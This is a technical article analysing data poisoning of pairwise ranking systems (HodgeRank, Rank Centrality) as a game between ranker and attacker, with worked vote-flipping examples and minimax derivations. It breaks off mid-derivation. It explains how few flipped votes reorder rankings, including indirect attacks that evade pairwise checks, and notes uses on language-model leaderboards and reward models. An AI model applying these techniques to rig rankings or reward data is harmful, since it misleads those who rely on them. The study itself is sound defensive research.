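# Poisoning of Ranking Systems as a Game Between Ranker and Attacker

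## Learning a ranking from comparisons, and how its data can be poisoned

Rank aggregation combines many judgements, usually about two things at a time, into a single ordered list. Chess federations rank players from game results, online shops rank products from clicks and purchases, and developers of language models rank those models from votes on which of two answers is better. In each case someone collects the judgements, and an algorithm uses them to score every item and sort the items by score. The ranker is the algorithm together with whoever operates it.

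A ranker often cannot tell whether a judgement is sincere. Anyone with a stake in the ranking can exploit this by adding false judgements, or by removing or reversing true ones, so that the ranker's own algorithm produces the wrong order. This person is the attacker, and the practice is called poisoning, which means changing the data a system learns from rather than the inputs it receives afterwards. Each side's best choice depends on what the other does with the data. Game theory studies this kind of mutual dependence, and *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses it to analyse poisoned rankings.

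### Comparisons and weights

A pairwise comparison is one recorded judgement that item i beats item j. Ralph Bradley, a statistician who came to such data through food tasting, explained in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that people judge tastes, smells and sounds more easily when they face few samples at once and their senses do not tire. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, add that most people can perhaps rank only five to nine alternatives at a time. They also note that comparisons avoid rating scales, which are arbitrary because one viewer's three stars may be another's four.

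The weight w_ij is the number of comparisons in which i beats j, so each pair of items has two weights, w_ij and w_ji. Bradley reprints a taste test of four variants of a product in which variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons. Nobody compared variants 3 and 4 with each other, but a ranker can still order them because both were compared with variants 1 and 2. Variant 3 won 72% of its comparisons with variant 1 and 27% of those with variant 2, while variant 4 won 60% and 19%. Such indirect evidence is available as long as the comparisons connect all the items, meaning that every group of items has at least one comparison with the rest.

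Most of the arithmetic will use a much smaller data set, in which item A beats item B six times and B beats A four times, so w_AB = 6 and w_BA = 4. Ten votes are weak evidence, because a fair coin comes up heads six or more times in ten tosses about 38% of the time.

### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

To get from weights to scores, a ranker needs some assumption about how quality produces wins. The best-known one gives each item i a positive strength γ_i and sets

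P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j).

An item three times as strong as its opponent wins three times in four. Multiplying all the strengths by the same number doesn't change the win probabilities, so users of the model fix the scale, for instance by making the strengths add up to 1. If we write u_i for the logarithm of γ_i, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j)), which depends only on the difference between the two scores.

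Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed the model first, for chess, in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it in 1952, and the usual name also honours Duncan Luce, who derived it from an axiom about choice. The standard way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the recorded outcomes most probable. For A and B, this gives strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, whose logarithms differ by about 0.41. For the taste test, Bradley obtained strengths of 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. These imply that variant 3 would beat variant 4 about 62% of the time, although no taster tried the two together.

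The model can do this because it has few parameters. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own win probability, but the model has only 99 free parameters. The drawback, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, is that it cannot represent a cycle. If rock usually beats scissors, scissors usually beats paper and paper usually beats rock, no set of strengths reproduces those probabilities. Their survey also describes two recent uses. Developers rank language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to votes on their answers, and they use the same formula to train reward models, which score answers so that a language model can learn from the scores.

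### HodgeRank

Jiang and colleagues proposed a ranking method that needs only least squares, the ordinary technique for fitting a line to scattered points. In HodgeRank each item has a score θ_i, which may be negative, and every recorded win of i over j counts as a noisy measurement that θ_i exceeds θ_j by 1. The ranker picks the scores that minimise

½ Σ w_ij (1 − θ_i + θ_j)²,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs, so that a pair with wins on both sides contributes two terms that pull against each other.

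If d is the gap θ_A − θ_B, the loss in the example is ½[6(1 − d)² + 4(1 + d)²] = 5 − 2d + 5d². Its slope, 10d − 2, is zero at d = 0.2. In general, the fitted gap between two items is wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, which here is (6 − 4)/10. The gap corresponds to a win probability of (1 + d)/2, here 60%, so HodgeRank and the Bradley-Terry-Luce model give the same win probability for these data and differ only in the scale of their scores. Only gaps matter, so a ranker may add any constant to all the scores. The usual choice makes them sum to zero, which gives A 0.1 and B −0.1. Signs vary between papers. Ma and colleagues print the loss with the two scores swapped, and taken literally, their formula gives the better item the lower score.

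Ties need their own rule. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which applies HodgeRank to language models, counts ties in the denominator, so adding ten ties to the six wins and four losses would halve the gap to 0.1.

With three items, the gaps between scores have to fit together. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 6 to 4. Taken alone, each pair implies a gap of 0.2. But if A is 0.2 above B and B is 0.2 above C, then A must be 0.4 above C, not 0.2. The least-squares scores are a compromise: 0.13, 0 and −0.13. If instead C beats A by 6 to 4, the votes form a cycle, all three scores are zero, and the method gives no ranking.

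Jiang and colleagues treat the residual, the part of the data that no scores can fit, as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A small residual means that the scores account for most of the voters' preferences, while a large one means that the preferences form cycles, either within triples of items or around longer loops. Cycles within triples are often harmless. For example, gourmets' preferences may form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while almost all of them prefer the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them. Honest voters can also produce cycles, so a large residual does not prove tampering.

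### Rank Centrality

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) instead scores items using a random walk. At each step, the walker either stays on its current item or moves to one that someone has compared with it. The probability of moving from i to j is proportional to the share of comparisons between i and j that j won, so the walker tends to move towards winners. An item's score is the fraction of time the walker spends on it in the long run. These fractions are called the stationary distribution of the walk because one further step leaves them unchanged.

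With two items, A and B, the walker moves from A to B with probability 0.4 and from B to A with probability 0.6, and otherwise stays where it is. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent when the walker is at A 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6. The scores are therefore 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, exactly the Bradley-Terry-Luce strengths. With more than two items, Negahban and colleagues divide all the moving probabilities by the largest number of opponents that any item has, so that the probabilities of leaving an item never add up to more than 1. The walker stays put with the remaining probability.

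An item scores well if it beats many others or if it beats others that score well. A false win over a leading item therefore shifts the walk more than a false win over an item at the bottom. The scores are unique if the comparisons connect all the items and each side of every compared pair has won at least once. If A had won all ten comparisons, a walker who reached A would never leave, and B would score zero based on only ten votes. Negahban and colleagues suggest making such scores less extreme by adding a small number of imaginary wins to both sides. With one extra win each, A's score in the 6-to-4 example falls from 0.6 to 7/12, or about 0.58.

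Their main theorem assumes that the outcomes are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, and that the pairs to compare are chosen at random. Then, with high probability, the relative error of the scores is at most proportional to the square root of log n / (kd), where n is the number of items, k the number of comparisons per pair and d, in this formula only, the average number of opponents per item. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. In simulations with 400 items, Rank Centrality did about as well as maximum likelihood, while ranking items by the share of comparisons they had won left an error that repeating the comparisons did not remove.

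This guarantee covers only random mistakes, which cancel out as votes accumulate. The theorem's assumptions exclude an attacker's votes, which don't cancel out because they all push the ranking in the same direction. This limit has some practical importance because these methods are now used on data that machines generate in bulk. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), for example, includes Rank Centrality, maximum likelihood and HodgeRank among its methods for combining preference judgements by AI models.

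### Adding, deleting and flipping

An attacker who wants B on top can add false wins for B, delete wins for A, or flip wins for A into wins for B. A flip has more effect per vote because it both deletes a win for A and adds one for B. The table applies each attack to the example.

| Change to the data | A beats B | B beats A | HodgeRank gap d | Rank Centrality scores of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
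| None | 6 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Flip one win of A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Flip two wins of A | 4 | 6 | −0.20 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Delete three wins of A | 3 | 4 | −0.14 | 0.43, 0.57 |
| Add three wins for B | 6 | 7 | −0.08 | 0.46, 0.54 |

Collecting more votes at the same win rate does not change the fraction an attacker must flip to force a tie. With 600 wins to 400, the gap is still 0.2, and the attacker must still flip a tenth of the votes. That is now a hundred votes instead of one, which is a real obstacle if each vote costs money or needs a separate account, but little obstacle if a script can cast them.

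An attacker can also change which of two items ranks higher without touching the votes between them. In the earlier example, A beats B and C, and B beats C, each by 6 to 4. If the attacker flips three of C's four wins over B, B beats C by 9 to 1, and HodgeRank gives B a score of 0.2, A 0.13 and C −0.33. B now leads the list, although A still beats B by 6 to 4. Flipping two votes between A and B would have produced the same order, so the indirect attack takes one more flip, but an operator who checked only the votes between A and B would find nothing wrong. The attack does increase the residual, because the votes among the three items are now less consistent with one another.

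Much of the research on fooling machine-learning systems concerns evasion, which means crafting an input that a trained system gets wrong. An attacker can use evasion against a classifier, such as a program that labels photographs, or poison its training data. Ma and colleagues explain that rank aggregation combines all the comparisons into one list in a single pass and takes no later input, so an attacker must tamper with the comparisons before the ranker combines them. Each comparison also has just two possible values, unlike a photograph, whose pixels can be adjusted in thousands of tiny ways. Choosing which comparisons to add, delete or flip is therefore a problem in whole numbers, which is generally harder to solve exactly than a smooth one.

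The argument holds for systems that only aggregate votes, but it is weaker for systems that also generalise. A reward model fitted to pairwise votes also scores answers that no voter has seen, which gives an attacker a second way to attack it.

### Measuring the damage

To say how far poisoning has moved a ranking, researchers need a measure of agreement between two orders of the same items. The usual one is Kendall tau. Take every pair of items, count the pairs that both lists put in the same order, subtract the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs:

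τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical lists and −1 for reversed lists. In the three-item attack, the order changed from A, B, C to B, A, C. Two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 1/3. Some papers instead report the Kendall tau distance, which is the number or share of disagreeing pairs, so a larger value means more damage.

Kendall tau weights all pairs equally. Swapping the first and second items in a list of ten reverses one of the 45 pairs and leaves τ at 0.96, but if the list decides an election, the swap changes the winner. Kendall tau is therefore better suited to measuring untargeted attacks, which only aim to damage the ranking, than targeted ones, which aim for a chosen winner or order.

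### Some terms from game theory

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. Matching pennies is one of the smallest instructive examples. Two players, Even and Odd, each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match and loses a penny to Odd if they differ. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

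A player's best reply is the choice that serves them best against a given choice by the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In matching pennies, no pair of definite choices is a Nash equilibrium. If Odd shows heads, Even's best reply is heads, but Odd's best reply to heads is tails. Even's best reply to tails is tails, and Odd's best reply to that is heads, which starts the cycle again.

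The players can escape the circle by using a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Odd shows heads with probability q. Even then expects to win q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 pennies by showing heads and 1 − 2q by showing tails. Even should always show heads if q is above one half and always show tails if it is below, but Odd could exploit either habit. Even is indifferent only when q = ½, and the same reasoning applies to Odd. The game's only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both players to toss their coins, and each then expects to break even.

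John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize their choices. But actual players may not end up at an equilibrium. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no step-by-step adjustment rule meeting a few modest requirements leads to Nash equilibria in every game, and they call Nash equilibrium an incomplete description of long-run behaviour.

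In a poisoned ranking, the ranker chooses scores and the attacker chooses weights, under rules that set who moves first and how much of the data the attacker may change. For a ranker who uses HodgeRank and wants the smallest loss, the best reply to any weights is simply the least-squares fit. With weights of 6 and 4, this fit gives a score gap of 0.2. If the attacker flips two votes, the weights become 4 and 6 and the gap becomes −0.2.

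## What each player wants, knows and may do

The two flips that change the score gap from 0.2 to −0.2 put B first, but HodgeRank's smallest loss is 4.8 on both the original and the poisoned votes. The flips help an attacker who wants B to win, but not one who wants the ranker to fit the data badly. The game therefore depends on what each player wants, and also on what they may choose, what they know and who moves first. Three models by largely the same researchers specify these differently: one from 2021, the 2022 model of Ma and colleagues, and the model in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

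### Aims

A ranker who only wants scores that fit the data received has no reason to mind the attack, since −0.2 is the correct gap for 4 wins against 6, whoever cast the votes. A ranker who wants the true order has a harder task. If the ranker knows that someone flipped exactly two votes in B's favour, undoing the flips restores the gap of 0.2. But if someone may have flipped up to two votes in either direction, A's honest total could be anything from 2 to 6 wins out of 10, and the ranker can't tell from the data which item is better.

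The ranker minimises the fitting loss in the 2021 model, and also in the 2022 model when it uses HodgeRank. In the 2024 model, the ranker tries to preserve the original ranking, which is the one the honest comparisons support. A ranker who already had that ranking would not need any votes, so the ranker's moves make more sense as a description of the honest stream of comparisons and any protection the operator gives that stream.

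The 2021 attacker wants a poisoned ranking that is at least as far from the true one as the clean ranking was, a condition that doing nothing also meets. But it actually maximises the ranker's loss. Kendall tau (τ) would be a more direct target, but the attacker would need to know the true order to use it. τ also changes only when the ranking's order changes, while the loss changes with every vote. In the example, if A is truly better, τ stays at 1 while A leads and drops to −1 once B leads.

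At the original gap of 0.2, each win for A adds ½(1 − 0.2)² = 0.32 to the loss, and each win for B adds ½(1 + 0.2)² = 0.72. Flipping a vote from A to B therefore raises the loss by 0.4, which is why loss can serve as a proxy for damage. Two flips raise the loss to 5.6 at the old gap, but it falls back to 4.8 when the ranker refits the gap. If the attacker made all ten votes favour B, the loss after refitting would be zero, although the order would be wrong. An attacker who wanted the largest loss after refitting would stop at five votes each, where the loss is 5.

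The loss is also a sum over votes, so deleting a win for A lowers it by 0.32 even though the deletion hurts A, and adding a win for A raises it. Averaging over votes removes this problem, and the 2021 model in effect averages by replacing counts with shares.

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that an attacker can do much less damage by maximising a poor stand-in for its real aim. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) compared attacks that added poisoned images equal to 3% of a training set of handwritten digits. One attack maximised the same training loss that the classifier minimised. Another maximised the loss on separate clean images, which is closer to the damage an attacker wants. Against a convolutional neural network, accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55% under the first attack and fell to 98.02% under the second. The attacks also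 searched for poisoned images in different ways, so the choice of aim may not explain the whole difference. Against logistic regression, a much simpler model, the two attacks lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 2.55 and 2.79 percentage points. HodgeRank is closer to logistic regression, because its loss is also convex (any local minimum is a global one), so the stand-in may work better against rankings than it did against the network.

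In the 2022 and 2024 models, the attacker wants a particular item to win. Ma and colleagues first define this goal as the set of all rankings with that item on top, and then as the set of all score vectors in which no other item scores higher. The second set is easier to optimise over because it is convex, so the average of two score vectors that put B on top also puts B on top. It also includes ties, so a single flip, which gives A and B equal scores, meets the definition.

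The game is zero-sum if the attacker maximises the loss that the ranker minimises. It is no longer zero-sum if the attacker wants B to win and the ranker wants a good fit, because two flips can satisfy both of them.

### Choices

A ranker can choose either specific scores, such as a gap of 0.2, or a rule, set in advance, that gives scores for every data set that might arrive. HodgeRank is a rule, because it turns any weights into scores. If the ranker moves last, the two options are equivalent, because picking the best scores for whatever data arrive amounts to following a rule. If the ranker moves first, or at the same time as the attacker, the choice matters a lot, because fixed scores can't respond to the votes.

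Some rules make an attack harder. Suppose A won last year, and the ranker announces that B will replace A only with a lead of more than four votes. If A leads 6 to 4, the attacker must now flip four votes instead of two to put B first. But the rule also keeps B second when B wins an honest vote 6 to 4.

The ranker does not choose among ranking rules in any of the three models. In the 2021 model, the ranker picks scores. In the 2022 model, the ranker is a mapping from weights to scores, which is always HodgeRank or Rank Centrality. In the 2024 model, the ranker chooses how many comparisons of each kind to select, and one of the same two methods then turns the mixture of honest and false comparisons into scores.

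The 2021 model has the most detailed account of what the attacker may do. With n items there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with its own weight. The attacker replaces the original weights w⁰ with new weights w, which must be whole numbers, not negative, and satisfy

Σ |w_ij − w⁰_ij| ≤ b, and |w_ij − w⁰_ij| ≤ l for every ordered pair.

The budget b limits the total change, and l limits the change to any one weight. The value of l may not exceed b or the largest original weight. Pairs that nobody has compared are included with weight zero, so the attacker can invent comparisons between them.

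Adding or deleting a vote uses 1 unit of this budget, while flipping a vote uses 2 because it changes two weights. Each unit used in B's favor reduces A's lead by one vote. With b = 2, the attacker can therefore turn A's 6 to 4 lead into a tie by flipping one win for A, deleting two wins for A or adding two for B. Of these, only the flip is allowed when l = 1.

With b = 4 and l = 2, the attack depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants B on top can flip two votes, which changes the count from 6–4 to 4–6. An attacker who wants to maximise the summed loss, measured at the original gap, would instead add two votes to each side, which makes the count 8–6 and leaves A on top.

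The number of possible attacks grows quickly with the number of items. If b = l = 2 and every original weight is at least 2, the attacker has 13 possible data sets for two items and 16,381 for ten, counting the original. The 2021 model also requires the attacker's change to be as small as possible, which, read literally, would mean changing nothing. The solved versions drop this requirement and limit how far the distribution of comparisons may move.

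In Ma and colleagues' 2022 model, the attacker may add, delete or flip any number of the votes within reach, but looks for the smallest change that produces the target scores. In their 2024 model, the attacker can only add comparisons, up to a maximum at each step. Ma and colleagues justify allowing only additions by pointing out that nobody can change the result of a finished match.

### Knowledge

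Both kinds of attacker in the 2021 model know the original votes and the ranking algorithm. The stronger kind also knows the scores the ranker obtained from those votes. For HodgeRank this extra knowledge adds little, because an attacker with the votes and the algorithm can compute the scores. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in 2022 that an attacker can simulate the scores if the algorithm is public. Keeping the scores secret helps only if the ranker also hides something else, such as some of the votes or a filter that discards suspicious ones.

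The 2022 model distinguishes between the attacker's access to the data and the feedback it gets from the ranker. The data are complete if the attacker can see and change every vote, and incomplete otherwise. Feedback is perfect if the attacker sees the scores the ranker obtained from the original data, and imperfect if it sees only their order.

Suppose the attacker can reach five of the ten votes. B won three of these and A won two, so B seems to be ahead on these votes alone. If the ranker publishes only the order, with A first, the attacker learns that the five hidden votes favour A by 4 to 1 or 5 to 0. Flipping A's two reachable wins would put B ahead if the hidden split is 4 to 1, but only force a tie if it is 5 to 0. If the ranker also publishes the gap of 0.2, the attacker can infer that the hidden split is 4 to 1 and that two flips are enough.

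Ma and colleagues call these cases games of complete or incomplete, and perfect or imperfect, information, but game theorists normally use these terms differently. For them, a game has perfect information if every player knows all the earlier moves when choosing, as in chess, and complete information if the players know one another's options and payoffs. Matching pennies has complete but imperfect information, since each player knows the options and payoffs but not which side of the coin the other has chosen. An attacker who has seen the clean scores may therefore still be playing a game of imperfect information. The terms "complete data" and "perfect feedback" avoid the confusion.

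How much an attacker needs to know depends on the system. In the digit experiments of Lu and colleagues, flipping labels, which requires only the data, lowered a three-layer neural network's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. Their own attack, which also used knowledge of the network and its training, lowered it by 1.5 points. An attacker on a two-item ranking needs to know less, since flipping wins for A into wins for B helps B under any sensible ranking rule.

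In the 2024 model, the attacker sees some or all of the comparisons collected so far, but none of the future ones. The ranker often does not know that an attacker exists. In that case it cannot deliberately choose a best reply to the attack, so the players need not reach a Nash equilibrium.

### Order of moves

*Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) defines the possible orders of play between a learner and a strategic opponent. In ranking, if both sides move simultaneously, neither sees the other's choice, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. If the attacker moves first, it picks the data that will work best after the ranker replies, while a ranker that moves first picks scores or a rule with the attacker's best reply in mind.

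Handina and Mazumdar treat data poisoning as a case in which the learner moves second, which fits a ranker who receives votes and then computes scores. Lu and colleagues consider either order of moves realistic, depending on whether the defender is aware of the threat. But if the ranker moves first by fixing the scores, an attacker who cares only about the ranking can do nothing, because the scores already determine it. With such an attacker, a game in which the ranker moves first is interesting only if the ranker chooses a rule for computing scores from votes.

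In a zero-sum game that has a Nash equilibrium, moving first or second makes no difference to the outcome. In other games, the order of moves can change the outcome, and it also affects whether extra options help a player. Handina and Mazumdar show that a learner who moves first never loses by having more models to choose from. They also construct a regression problem in which an extra feature hurts a learner who moves second. The feature improves the fit to any given data, but the opponent anticipates the richer model and picks data that leave the learner worse off. By the same logic, a more flexible ranking method is not necessarily safer.

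The 2021 model's labels do not quite match its formulas. The attack with known scores is called dynamic, and the attacker is described as anticipating the ranker's reaction. In the formula, the ranker first fits the clean votes, and the attacker then maximises the loss at those scores. The ranker then refits on the poisoned votes, but the attacker's calculation does not include this step. The attack with unknown scores is a static game, in which both players move at once, but the ranker also refits afterwards.

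The order of play is simpler in the 2022 model, where the attacker supplies the data and the ranker then computes the scores. In each round of the 2024 model, the honest source contributes comparisons, and the attacker looks at whatever part of the record is visible and inserts false comparisons before the next round begins.

| Model | Aims | Choices | Attacker's knowledge | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
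| 2021, static | Ranker lowers the loss; attacker raises it | Ranker picks scores; attacker changes weights within limits | Votes and algorithm | Simultaneous, then the ranker refits |
| 2021, dynamic | Ranker lowers the loss; attacker raises it | Ranker picks scores; attacker changes weights within limits | Votes, algorithm and clean scores | Ranker, attacker, then the ranker refits |
| 2022 | Ranker aggregates the data received; attacker wants a chosen winner | Ranker applies a fixed rule; attacker adds, deletes or flips votes without a budget | All or some votes; clean scores or only their order | Attacker, then ranker |
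| 2024 | Ranker preserves the original ranking; attacker wants a chosen winner | Ranker selects comparisons; attacker only adds them | All or some past comparisons, no future ones | Repeated rounds |

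## The game with simultaneous moves

The static model of 2021 is the easiest of these games to solve, because it is zero-sum in the fitting loss. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attack against Estimating from Pairwise Comparisons*, write the game as

min over θ, max over w: ½ Σ w_ij (1 − θ_i + θ_j)²,

where θ stands for the ranker's scores and w for the weights, which the attacker picks within its limits. Taken literally, this describes a ranker who fixes the scores first and an attacker who then finds the worst weights for those scores. In a static game neither player sees the other's choice, so the formula is right only if the order of moves makes no difference.

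In matching pennies, whichever player has to show a definite side first loses a penny. Going second never hurts in a zero-sum game, because the second player can reply to whatever the first has done. A minimax theorem gives conditions under which going second doesn't help either.

### Why a saddle point exists

With the weights fixed, the loss is convex in the scores because each term is a square multiplied by a nonnegative weight. This means that the loss at the average of two score vectors is at most the average of their losses. With the scores fixed, every win of i over j adds the same amount to the loss, so the loss is linear in the weights, and a data set halfway between two others has a loss halfway between theirs.

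John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers payoffs that are linear in each player's choice, such as expected winnings when both players randomise. The squared loss is not linear in the scores, but a later theorem by Maurice Sion covers it. Sion's theorem applies when the payoff is continuous, convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's choice (a linear payoff counts as concave). Both players must also choose from convex sets, at least one of which is compact (for lists of numbers, this means bounded and including its own boundary). The value of the game is then the same whoever moves first. The ranking game meets these conditions, which are slightly stronger than Sion's own.

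The limits b and l make the attacker's set compact. If the weights must be whole numbers, the set is not convex, because it contains 5 wins and 6 wins but not 5.5. Sion's theorem therefore applies only if the attacker may choose fractional weights. Fractional weights make sense as proportions, since half a vote in ten is equivalent to 50 votes in 1,000, but a game played in whole votes can lack an equilibrium.

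The remaining problem is that the ranker may choose any scores, so the set of scores is not compact, and a function on such a set can get ever closer to a lower bound without reaching it, as e^−x does. Ma and colleagues simply state that the set is compact, but this loses no generality. List the items by score and suppose that two neighbours on the list are 3 points apart. Every pair with one item above this jump and one below it then has a gap of at least 3, although the loss on a win is smallest at a gap of 1. Narrowing the jump to 1 lowers the loss on every recorded win across it, in either direction, whatever the weights are. The ranker can therefore ignore all scores with a jump larger than 1. If the scores also sum to zero, the n items lie within n − 1 points of one another, and the worst-case loss reaches its minimum on this bounded range.

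The game therefore has a saddle point, a pair θ\* and w\* for which

loss(θ\*, w) ≤ loss(θ\*, w\*) ≤ loss(θ, w\*)

for every other choice w or θ. The right-hand inequality means that θ\* is the least-squares fit to w\*. The ranker's final refit therefore changes nothing at a saddle point. It also means that the attacker can bring about the equilibrium alone. If the attacker hands over w\*, a ranker who knows nothing of any game and just runs HodgeRank arrives at θ\*.

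Neither player needs to randomise, unlike in matching pennies. The loss is linear in the weights, so a lottery over data sets has the same expected loss as their average. If fractional weights are allowed, the attacker can choose that average directly. The ranker does worse by randomising. On data of 5 wins each, a gap of 0 gives a loss of 5, while a coin toss between gaps of 0.2 and −0.2 gives an expected loss of 5.2.

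In a supplement, Ma and colleagues swap the minimum and the maximum for a more careful ranker, who may correct suspicious comparisons but incurs a penalty proportional to the correction. The loss is still convex in the ranker's choices and linear in the weights, so Sion's theorem allows the swap as long as neither player's choice alters what the other may choose. One of their formulas violates this condition because it limits the ranker's corrections by a bound that depends on the poisoned weights.

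### The 6-to-4 example

Let the attacker flip s wins of A into wins for B, with a negative s for flips in the other direction. The weights become 6 − s and 4 + s, and the loss at a gap of d is

½[(6 − s)(1 − d)² + (4 + s)(1 + d)²] = 5 − 2d + 5d² + 2sd.

The attacker may flip at most k votes either way, where k is no more than 4 because B has only four wins. Only the last term depends on s. If the ranker puts A ahead, so that d is positive, the attacker's best reply is to flip k votes towards B. If the ranker puts B ahead, the best reply is to flip k votes towards A. At d = 0 every flip is worth the same, namely nothing. The worst loss the ranker can suffer at a gap of d is therefore

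5 − 2d + 5d² + 2k|d|.

For positive d, the slope of this expression is 10d − 2 + 2k, which is zero at d = (1 − k)/5. This is the equilibrium gap when k is below 1. When k is 1 or more, the slope is positive for every positive d, so the ranker does best with a gap of 0. The data must then make 0 the best fit, which happens only at 5 wins each.

| Flips allowed, k | Votes at equilibrium | Gap | Loss |
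|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 to 4 | 0.2 | 4.80 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 to 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.95 |
| 1 | 5 to 5 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 5 to 5 | 0 | 5.00 |

An attacker who may flip four votes thus flips just one, which leaves A and B tied. The tie is the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing strategy. Two flips would put B ahead, but the attacker could then raise the loss by flipping votes towards A. If k = 2 and the players take turns at best replies, the attacker's next data set is 8 to 2 in A's favour, the ranker answers with a gap of 0.6, the attacker goes back to 4 to 6, and the cycle repeats forever.

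The same calculation works for any two items. If A leads by m votes out of M, the equilibrium gap is (m − 2k)/M, or zero if 2k is at least m. The ranker subtracts from A's lead the largest lead that k flips could have faked and reports a tie if nothing remains. Statisticians call this soft thresholding, and it appears wherever an absolute value such as 2k|d| penalises an estimate. When nobody attacks, this caution makes the ranker fit the votes less well. With k = 0.5, the ranker's gap of 0.1 gives a loss of 4.85 on the honest votes instead of 4.80, and with k = 1 the ranker declares a tie even though A won 6 to 4.

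With three items, the attacker can erase the order without making every pair a tie. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 6 to 4, and that the attacker may flip k votes in total. Each flip adds twice the gap between the two items' scores to the loss, so the attacker spends all its flips on the widest gap, the one between A and C. For k up to 2, the equilibrium scores are (2 − k)/15 for A, 0 for B and −(2 − k)/15 for C. One flip halves the scores. Flipping two of the thirty votes creates a cycle and brings all three scores to zero, whereas making every pair a tie would take three flips.

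An equilibrium cannot completely reverse a ranking if the attacker keeps the number of votes fixed and is free to leave the data unchanged. If the ranker gives every item the same score, its loss is exactly ½ per vote, whatever the attacker does. Scores that reverse a unanimous order give a loss of more than ½ on every original vote, so the ranker would never choose them. More generally, at equilibrium, the winner's score minus the loser's, averaged over the original votes, is never negative, although individual pairs may still change places.

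The limits in the 2021 model apply to counts, so the attacker can also raise the summed loss by adding votes. With 6 votes for A, 4 for B and a budget of b = 4, an attacker that can change a single weight by up to 4 adds one vote for A and three for B at equilibrium, making the count 7 to 7. If it can change each weight by at most l = 2, its best reply to any scores is to add two votes to each side, and A keeps a lead of 1/7.

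### From whole votes to a Wasserstein ball

The game cannot be solved by hand in this way for long lists, and choosing the best attack in whole votes is an integer programme, which is hard to solve in general, even when it is linear. Ma and colleagues therefore replace the counts with shares, which need not correspond to whole numbers of votes. They write p_ij for the share of all original comparisons in which i beats j, and q_ij for the poisoned share. They also replace b and l with one limit, α, on the distance between the original and the poisoned distribution.

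They measure this distance with the Wasserstein distance, which comes from the problem of moving earth. If one distribution is a heap of sand and another is the shape the heap should take, a transport plan specifies how much sand moves from each place to each other place. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that the sand can travel under any plan. All distributions within a given distance of the original form a Wasserstein ball. This ball serves here as the uncertainty set, and the ranker guards against the worst distribution in it.

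In the ranking game the heap is very simple. It consists of N = n(n − 1) equal grains, one for each ordered pair of items, and a grain's position is its pair's share of the comparisons. A grain may slide to a larger or smaller share, but it always belongs to the same pair. In the 6-to-4 example there are two grains, at 0.6 and 0.4. Flipping one vote in ten slides both of them by 0.1, so that they meet at 0.5. Splitting a grain would gain the attacker nothing, because the loss depends only on where the pieces are on average and scattering them adds to the cost. The Wasserstein ball thus comes down to an ordinary round ball of share vectors:

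(1/N) Σ (q_ij − p_ij)² ≤ α.

The right-hand side should be α², because the definition of the ball uses α to limit the distance, not its square. But Ma and colleagues use α when they solve the game, and so do the formulas below. Under this convention, one flip in ten corresponds to α = 0.01.

How much an attacker can do with a given α depends heavily on the number of items. Suppose that voters have compared all pairs equally often and always agreed. Each winning direction then has a share of 2/N, where N is the number of ordered pairs, and reversing every vote requires an α of 4/N². This is 1 for two items, about 0.0005 for ten and about 0.00000004 for a hundred. An α that allows almost no change with two items can therefore let the attacker change the votes without limit in a longer list.

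### The dual problem

The residual r_ij = 1 − θ_i + θ_j is the difference between 1, the value for a win of i over j, and the score difference θ_i − θ_j. With shares in place of counts, Ma and colleagues' loss is (1/N) Σ q_ij r_ij²/2. For fixed scores, the attacker chooses the shares q within the ball that maximize this loss. A single constraint links all the pairs, and the standard method is to replace it with a penalty term in the objective.

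Let the attacker go wherever it likes, but charge it λ for each unit of squared movement, and credit it with λα for the movement that the budget allows. It now maximises

λα + (1/N) Σ [q_ij r_ij²/2 − λ(p_ij − q_ij)²].

For any positive penalty weight, the maximum of this expression is at least as large as the most the attacker could achieve inside the ball, because the penalty on a data set inside the ball never exceeds the credit. The two are equal at the right weight. This is strong duality, which holds here because the loss is linear in q, the ball is convex, and p lies strictly inside it.

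With a price in place of the shared limit, each pair is a separate problem. The slope of the bracket with respect to q_ij is r_ij²/2 + 2λ(p_ij − q_ij). Setting it to zero gives

q_ij = p_ij + r_ij²/(4λ),

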